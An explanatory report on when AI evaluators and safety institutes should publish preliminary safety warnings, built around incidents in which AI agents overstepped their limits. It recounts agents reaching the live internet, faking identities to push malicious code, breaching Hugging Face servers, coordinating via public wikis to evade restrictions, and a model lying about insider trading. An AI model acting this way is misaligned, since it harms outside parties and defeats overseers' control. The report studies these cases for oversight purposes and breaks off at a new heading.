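# When AI Overseers Should Publish Safety Concerns Before Their Evidence Is Conclusive

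## Who tests AI systems and whom they can tell

AI companies test their own systems, and since 2023 a few outside organisations have tested them too. The outside organisations look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, and for unintended behaviour, such as an AI system deceiving the people who run it. In this report, "overseers" are these outside organisations, which include evaluators, auditors and government safety institutes, and a system's "developer" is the company that builds it.

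Overseers often learn that something may be wrong well before they can say how serious it is. Suppose a tester sets an AI system the same task 200 times, and in four of those runs the system uses a password without permission and then leaves this out of its report. That is 2% of runs, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The tester does not know what triggered the behaviour or whether it would happen in a real office. To find out, the tester has to vary the task, read the records and perhaps ask the developer how it trained the system, which may take months. In the meantime, people are using the system, or the developer is about to release it. The tester has a signal, an observation that suggests a new danger but does not yet establish it, and must choose whether to tell the public now, tell only the developer or a government, or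 wait.

### Three kinds of overseer

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. Its stated mission includes publishing the evidence. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

How much access METR gets depends on the developer. In early 2025 it tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. METR lists both tests as having no company involvement, so it had roughly the same access as any skilled member of the public. It had much more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works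 through a problem before it answers. Each also gave METR non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made one highly robust.

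According to METR (2026), each unreleased model it evaluates gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can read the model's output. METR also warns staff against even confirming that it has no access to something, since a denial gives information away too.

An auditor has closer access to a company, and the company often pays for the audit. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for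 what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work but holds that pooled or government funding would be better.

The word "auditor" may be too strong. Accountants audit a company's books against settled rules, but AI safety has no equivalent, as Cotra, a member of METR's staff, points out in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. The line between evaluator and auditor is also becoming less clear. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access too.

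That access gave METR a fuller account than the public received. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Readers know about the difference between the two versions because METR could describe it. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

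The UK AI Security Institute, a government overseer, tests AI models before and after their release. It launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. In its first year it evaluated 16 models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive information. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests (AI Safety Institute, 2024), and it planned from the start to publish only some of its results.

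The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Developers decide for themselves whether to release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel companies to hand over models, so it depends on their goodwill. It also depends on foreign governments. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in October by *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

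### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation tests a model, a trained system that takes in text and produces more text. Testers often turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it take a series of steps without help. They run each task many times because the same model can act differently on each attempt. Each run produces a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did, which the testers or other AI systems working for them read to find out what happened.

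In a demonstration for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had a language model manage a share portfolio for a fictional company. The researchers made the model aware that insider trading is illegal. They then put it under pressure with messages suggesting that the company might go bankrupt, and had a "colleague" pass on a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the shares 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information at the time, it frequently said no, and it wrote its reasoning for the denial in a private notepad that the researchers had provided. In its account of the work, the AI Safety Institute cautioned that this was a single example and did not show how likely such behaviour would be in real use.

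Other evaluations put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers, which is quick and easy to repeat. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the institute saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its defences. Human uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Some volunteers attempt a harmful task with the model's help while others use existing tools such as web search, and the difference between the groups' results measures what the model adds.

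Testers sometimes work without a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so finding the upper limit of its ability requires removing the refusals. Determined users may also remove the safeguards anyway. When the institute and Faculty tried to bypass language models' safeguards in 2023, basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

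For similar reasons, testers may give an agent the tools a real attacker would have. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says agents in one of the institute's cyber tests had internet access for this reason, and a few used it against real targets outside the test. Results from such tests are evidence of what a model can do under those conditions. Ordinary customers, who have fewer tools and use the model with its safeguards on, may never see similar behavior.

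Evaluations can also miss problems, because testers may not draw out everything a model can do and rare behaviour may not appear during testing. If the tester in the opening example had seen no password theft in 200 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%.

### Four audiences

The developer is usually the first to hear of a concern and can do the most with one that is unproven. It has the model, the training data and usage records, so it can try to reproduce the behaviour and find the cause. It can also fix a flaw before anyone knows how much the flaw matters. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, and a developer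 can start fixing such vulnerabilities the day it hears of them. But the developer can also decide that a concern is unimportant, and no one else can object unless the overseer has told them too.

A government told of a concern in confidence can question the developer, compare the concern with its own intelligence, commission more tests, or warn the people who protect power stations and hospitals. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, then the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, describes evaluations as giving governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Many governments, however, have no power to stop a release. Overseers sometimes tell governments through open testimony instead, which reaches the public on the same day. METR's president, Chris Painter, did this in September 2026, in written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving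 AI agents.

Affected third parties are people and organisations outside the developer whom the danger would reach first, such as a business whose network an agent has entered or a hospital that relies on the model. They need to know less than a government does. A business can change its passwords and check its logs without knowing why the agent acted as it did or how often other agents do the same. Even weak evidence may therefore be useful to the business if it is specific enough to act on.

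The public is the largest and most varied audience. Customers can stop using a product or use it more carefully, other researchers can try to repeat the finding, journalists and legislators can press the developer for answers, and rival developers can check their own models for the same fault. The public also includes people who want to exploit the fault. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety; another is the commercial value of facts about its computing power and training. Most people cannot check an unproven concern themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the overseer. Publication cannot be undone, but an overseer that has told only the developer or a government can still publish later.

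### False alarm, miss and delay

An overseer with a signal can go wrong in three ways. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that turns out to be absent or much smaller than stated. A miss is a real danger that no one warned about in time. Delay is the time between when an overseer could have warned of a real danger and when it does.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent or much smaller than stated |
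|---|---|---|
| The overseer warned | Correct warning, though perhaps after a delay | False alarm |
| The overseer stayed silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The overseer chooses a row of the table without knowing which column applies. In the password example, a tester who warns after four runs in 200 has given a correct warning if the behaviour turns up in ordinary offices, and a false alarm if it came from some quirk of the test. The table leaves out time, so it has no cell for delay. If the tester waits three months, confirms the behaviour and then publishes, the case goes in the same cell as a warning on the first day, even though customers spent those months exposed to a danger the tester already suspected. If the damage happens before the tester publishes, the case counts as a miss.

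An overseer also has more options than the two rows show, because it can tell some audiences before others or tell them different amounts. It can tell the developer today and the public on a fixed date. It can give a business the details it needs to protect itself and tell everyone else only that an investigation is under way. It can publish the finding but withhold the method that produced it. It can also spend one more week on the test most likely to settle the matter, and then decide.

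## What an interim warning claims

An overseer with a signal usually knows some things for certain and others hardly at all. In the password example, the four transcripts are beyond doubt and almost everything else is open. Calling the evidence "inconclusive" hides this difference, because the word covers five separate questions:

1. Did the behaviour happen? A single transcript can settle this, once the tester has checked that the system really did what the transcript records.
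2. How often does it happen? The answer takes many runs, and the runs must not affect one another.
3. What caused it? Testers have to change one feature of the test at a time and watch the result.
4. Does it happen outside the test? Records of real use would help most, and the developer usually holds them.
5. How much harm could follow? That depends on the people and computers at the receiving end as well as on the model.

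Evidence that helps answer one question may not help answer another. With a thousand more runs of the password test, the tester could measure the rate in that test precisely but would learn nothing more about real offices. An overseer can therefore be sure that something happened while admitting that it cannot yet answer the other four questions.

An interim warning is a public statement of a safety concern that an overseer issues while still investigating and labels as unfinished. A final report comes after the investigators have done their planned work and gives their settled answers, including "we could not find out". A leak may appear as early as an interim warning, but someone releases it without the organisation's consent, and nobody has decided which of its claims the evidence supports or promised to correct it. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing from inside an organisation, often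 against the employer's wishes, whereas an interim warning may describe a danger that is nobody's fault.

A call for regulation goes beyond what someone has observed to what governments or companies should do about it. One document can contain both observations and recommendations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic gave a preliminary view of why its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, listed questions it had not yet answered, and urged the industry to adopt a verifiable way of coordinating the pace of AI development. A reader can accept the findings and reject the policy, but combining them makes it easier for a sceptic to suspect that the policy shaped the findings.

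### The UK institute's notice of 4 August 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) detected data leaving one of its test systems through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. UK AISI told the public a week later in its *Incident Report*.

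The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

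The institute was firm that the behaviour had happened, calling it "possible, sustained, and new", and it had good grounds. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the institute's staff went through all 122 runs, more than 212,000 messages in total. Much of the activity also took place in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and GitHub confirmed that some of it broke the site's rules.

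It also described the conditions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive people.

The institute listed three causes without ranking them: the task was hard, internet access was open, and faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. It added that the faulty prompts could not fully explain the behavior, since the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

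UK AISI said it did not know how likely the behaviour was in other settings or outside tests. It also could not tell when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional exercise. UK AISI had found no harm, but it warned that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

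The institute told the public last. It briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day of detection, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reported that, on the day of the notice, OpenAI published its own account of what its model had done, so OpenAI had evidently heard beforehand too.

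A firm answer to the first question covers only the cases found so far. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during tests, which it had found in a quick search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The total was therefore wrong for several weeks, although the three original reports were right. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

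### What 10 runs in 122 can support

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If the institute repeated the exercise it would probably get a somewhat different figure by luck alone, and a 95% interval shows how large that effect could be. One standard method, Wilson's, uses the observed share *p* = 0.082, the number of runs *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95%:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.0947 ± 0.0496

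The interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, but the calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run on the list involved access credentials that another agent had left behind. Counting such runs separately can overstate the number of independent incidents.

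The true interval is therefore wider by an unknown amount. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent runs, the interval would be about 3.6% to 17.8%. The 8.2% estimate may also be too high for agents working alone, since some of the ten might have behaved properly if they had found nothing to reuse.

The figure also combines models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even if the runs had been independent, the interval would be roughly 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs (about 3%), with an interval of 0.5% to 14.5%. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a tenth of its runs would still show no misbehavior in nine runs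 almost 40% of the time.

The count of 19 actions is even less useful as a measure of frequency, because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The institute could have counted that effort as five actions or fifty, depending on how finely it divided the work.

All these intervals concern further runs of the same test, with open internet access, no cyber classifiers and a difficult hacking task. The 122 runs cannot be used to calculate how often a model would behave this way when an office worker asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. The institute began to scan about 40,000 older evaluation samples for similar behaviour, but those also came from tests rather than everyday use.

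### How commentators received it

Commentators mostly argued about what had caused the events, not whether they had happened. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had let the agents use the internet so freely, but given that choice and the missing filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" (Willison, 2026). Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought that talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions behind the incident.

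In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, the organisation behind the insider-trading demonstration. Hobbhahn wanted people to take the behaviour "extremely seriously". Similar incidents had occurred at several companies with strong commercial reasons to prevent them, which he took as a sign that the problem was hard to fix.

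Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected the incidents Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding days were a publicity stunt to show off how powerful their models were. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described similar theories about both the institute's evaluation and the companies' tests. One was that the developers and a group of safety advocates associated with the institute wanted rules that would stifle open-source competitors. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, dismissed the idea of a conspiracy and blamed poor security. He judged that the agents had gone well beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition.

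The stunt theory does not fit the institute well. It sells no models, people outside it had seen the malicious code, and the notice was embarrassing. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. But readers had to rely almost entirely on the institute's word about the causes and what the agent believed, and it declined interview requests from *Scientific American*. The Cabinet Office, which oversees the institute, did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes.

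### What the follow-up found in October

The institute published its follow-up on 23 October, 80 days after the notice. By then it was calling the August report a "first step" (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), has two parts. In one, the researchers replayed the incident with changes to learn why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In the other, they looked for the same behaviour in new situations and other models.

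When an agent's record of its work on a long task grows too long, the agent continues from a summary. For the replay, the researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. From there, they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

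With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The institute guessed in its August technical report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Judging by this result, they would probably have prevented most of it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer OpenAI model. In the scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, adding one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced unsanctioned actions against outside targets from 26 runs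 in 50 to 4 in 49.

In August the institute could not say what the agent had believed. The October study proposed that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reach whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. In August, Anthropic had reached a similar preliminary view of its own incidents.

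Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the deeper cause is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it reasoned badly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training that could confirm this. They also relied heavily on what models write about their own reasoning, which may not be accurate. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

For the second part, the researchers tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

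| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The August finding was therefore not limited to one model or company. The table is also a partial answer to Willison's and Mitchell's objection. All eight models faced the same scenarios without their cyber classifiers, so the set-up alone cannot explain why one attacked in most runs and others never did. A low attack rate is not always a sign of good conduct, though. When GPT-5.5 held back, it usually cited a practical obstacle rather than the harm or the rules, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have attacked.

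Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from this suspicion.

The new scenarios opened with a list of failed attempts, and the guidance for generating them described situations likely to bring out the behaviour, so the 60% does not correct the 21% from the original test. It also provides no further evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers studied only cybersecurity challenges and wrote that they had no evidence about how far the results apply elsewhere.

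### A developer's notice: OpenAI and Astra

Three days after the institute's notice, OpenAI issued a preliminary warning about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, and no model had yet gone beyond the level called High. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

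On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a view it had formed only the night before. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" that threshold. The earlier wording means only that tests had not excluded the possibility, whereas the later wording means that OpenAI also saw some evidence for it. A reader cannot tell from either phrase whether the chance was 10% or 90%.

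OpenAI confirmed its warning on 1 September, 25 days after the first notice. *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model meets the threshold and is the first that OpenAI has placed there. It also gave evidence that the August posts had lacked. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate expert-led work, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI planned to release Astra with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

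The Astra notices were about a model's abilities, whereas the institute had reported on how models behaved. The five questions still apply, but their relative importance changes. One successful attack on a well-protected system is strong evidence of an ability, even if the model rarely repeats it. There is also less doubt about whether the ability exists outside the test when the target is a real browser.

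OpenAI also differed from an overseer in that it held all the evidence and could act on it at once. By its own account, the action was expensive. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, in response both to Astra and to an earlier incident in which its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Outsiders had no test results to examine for more than three weeks, and OpenAI itself later declared the warning correct. Saying that a product may be dangerously capable also implies that it is very capable, and OpenAI gave the news first to a journalist, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows. The suspicion of a publicity stunt is therefore more plausible here than it was against the institute, although the cost of the pauses and the evidence of 1 September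 both count against it.

OpenAI's reassurances about Astra were harder to confirm than its warning. On 1 September it called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend. It had set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. When Souly and colleagues tested the same two models that month, also without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, Astra did worse, trying to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different targets, which may explain part of the disagreement. Astra's view of the institute's simulation may explain another part. In the October study, it stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it believes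 they are real.

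## The case for warning early

The UK institute and OpenAI both warned the public in August 2026 before they had finished investigating, and later findings largely confirmed their warnings. Two good outcomes are not enough to justify a general policy. The general argument for warning early has five premises, some better supported than others, and two further episodes from 2026 help test them. In both, OpenAI kept quiet. Because OpenAI is a developer, these episodes are only indirect evidence about overseers.

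### 1. People stay exposed while evidence accumulates

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented example of people staying exposed, because OpenAI published a timeline of the weeks before it. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research looked mostly at 7–13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the earlier dates.

OpenAI used Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, to supply software to its agents so that they would not need the internet. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents began using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the program to reach the internet. A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to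 Artifactory.

OpenAI worked out much of this afterwards, but its staff noticed some of it at the time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

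On 4 July the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and the next day responders discovered the administrator-level takeover. They blocked the routes they knew about, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the night of 9 July an agent had found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The public learned of the breach from Hugging Face on 16 July and of OpenAI's part in it on 21 July.

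OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog summary says "should" instead of "could", as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out.

A sceptic could still object that exposure is a reason to warn only if the warning would reduce it. Suppose OpenAI had published a short notice in early June saying that its agents were leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet without permission. The notice might have helped mostly by informing the OpenAI leaders responsible for responding to incidents, who in early July still did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. They would probably have read the notice before the company published it.

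Time mattered because, during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available, OpenAI was still training the model that later did most of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded models for using such unintended methods.

Hugging Face might have benefited too. In May, agents had already used its users' access tokens, which were exposed online. On 10 July, an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. An earlier warning could have prompted Hugging Face to look for such credentials and cancel them, if OpenAI knew by then that its agents were using them.

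An earlier warning would probably not have changed other parts of the story. The agents discovered the flaws in Hugging Face's servers in July, so a June notice could not have described them. Warning people about the Artifactory flaw would not have contained the agents either, because OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and the agents found a new one within days. Nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the test. The most useful warning would have been about the agents' behaviour, but it would have helped mainly OpenAI's leaders and Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have told both privately. The first premise therefore supports warning somebody early, but it supports warning the public only if people the overseer cannot reach privately could use the information.

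### 2. Some people can act on partial information

In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report this in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of research on AI risk. The companies acted without establishing that the danger was real. People with far fewer resources can also act on an unconfirmed warning if it is specific. For example, a business can change its passwords after hearing that an AI agent has entered its network.

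One objection is that an overseer can tell such people privately and spare everyone else the worry. The three developers had their own test results and full control of their models, but a member of the public who reads that a model "may" be dangerous has neither, and may only be able to worry.

But private notice works only if the overseer knows whom to notify. Between May and July 2026, agents that investigators linked to OpenAI left messages on obscure websites. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that these included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. An overseer would be very unlikely to have these people on a contact list.

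Public notice might not have reached them either, since none of them answered Reuters. A better example is the operator of DseWiki, a German programming wiki, who spent hours cleaning up after agents that left thousands of messages there. When pages began to disappear in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The operator could have learned from even a two-sentence notice that AI agents were responsible and that blocking editing would be better than deleting pages. OpenAI had not contacted Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, by the time Reuters spoke to him in September.

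### 3. Publication brings in evidence the overseer could not get alone

The public learned of DseWiki because of an earlier disclosure. After the news about Hugging Face, researchers working with Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, wondered whether other agents had left traces on the public web. Agents allowed only to read web pages can still write on old websites where opening a specially made link changes a page. The researchers asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which software has this weakness, and its list included early wikis. Willison (2026) retraced the search in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

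In late August it led them to DseWiki, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found about 18,000 posts in which AI agents shared answers to timed research tasks and ways around their restrictions. On 4 September Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on the website collusion.wiki. They called their findings preliminary and listed open questions.

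#### What the attribution rested on

The group had no access to OpenAI's records, so it had to identify the agents from external evidence. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents used names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The agents were working on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the wiki repeatedly.

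Each clue has another possible explanation. Anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, many companies rent computers from Azure, and OpenAI's staff might have been looking into someone else's agents that were using the company's name. But all four clues together are much harder to explain if OpenAI wasn't involved. Reuters also had two anonymous sources familiar with the matter.

The report's headings were suitably cautious: the agents "appear to be" OpenAI's, and the authors "believe" that OpenAI discovered the message board. The summary that appears with links to the page on social media was less cautious, ending with "OpenAI noticed and said nothing."

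OpenAI at first said it could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the authors had refused its request for access. It would not say whether the agents were its own, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). A day after publication, it confirmed they were. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement, which refers to "our agents" writing to "several internet sites".

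#### What outsiders added

The researchers had published their data along with their conclusions. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how the agent found sites that the report had not mentioned. Other people matched identical strings of text, or looked for agents trying to answer the same obscure question about cancer in Iowa.

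By 9 September, Reuters had reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, had found traces on at least 10 more sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23. These lists overlap, so adding the numbers would count some sites more than once.

Slade Byrd told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that the new sites also showed activity before and after the period in the original report. DeGraff found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was public, but the agents had got around the site's restrictions on bots.

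Publication can also bring in bad evidence. People who go looking for rogue agents may see them where there are none, and a list of suspicious sites can grow faster than anyone can check it. Axios reported that much of the new material lacked independent confirmation and that volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. Reuters also could not verify every claim. It would therefore be too strong to say that OpenAI's agents used 23 more sites.

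An overseer could try to avoid this by showing its data to a few chosen experts, but it probably would not have chosen a former congressional aide, or someone whose main contribution was an evening's work with an AI agent. Open data also lets other people check a match and reject it. The greater limitation is that outsiders could add evidence only about how far the activity had spread and how long it had lasted. They could not see OpenAI's training records, which held the reasons for it.

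#### If the attribution had been wrong

If the agents had belonged to another developer, or to a prankster who signed them with OpenAI's name, OpenAI would have had to search its own records to prove the agents weren't its own, then persuade people to believe the result. The critic Gary Marcus called for a congressional investigation on the day of publication. Anonymous insiders were already alleging a cover-up, so a truthful denial might have looked like part of it. The real operator would have had no reason to check its systems, and its agents might have kept going.

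The central observation would still have been true. The posts were on the wiki, agents had cooperated to get around restrictions, and the site owners needed to clean up. An overseer can limit the damage from such a mistake by separating what happened from who was responsible and giving a confidence level for each. The paper's headings did this, but its title, which named OpenAI, did not. OpenAI could also have been asked before publication, since its records could settle the question.

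### 4. Silence that comes to light later costs trust

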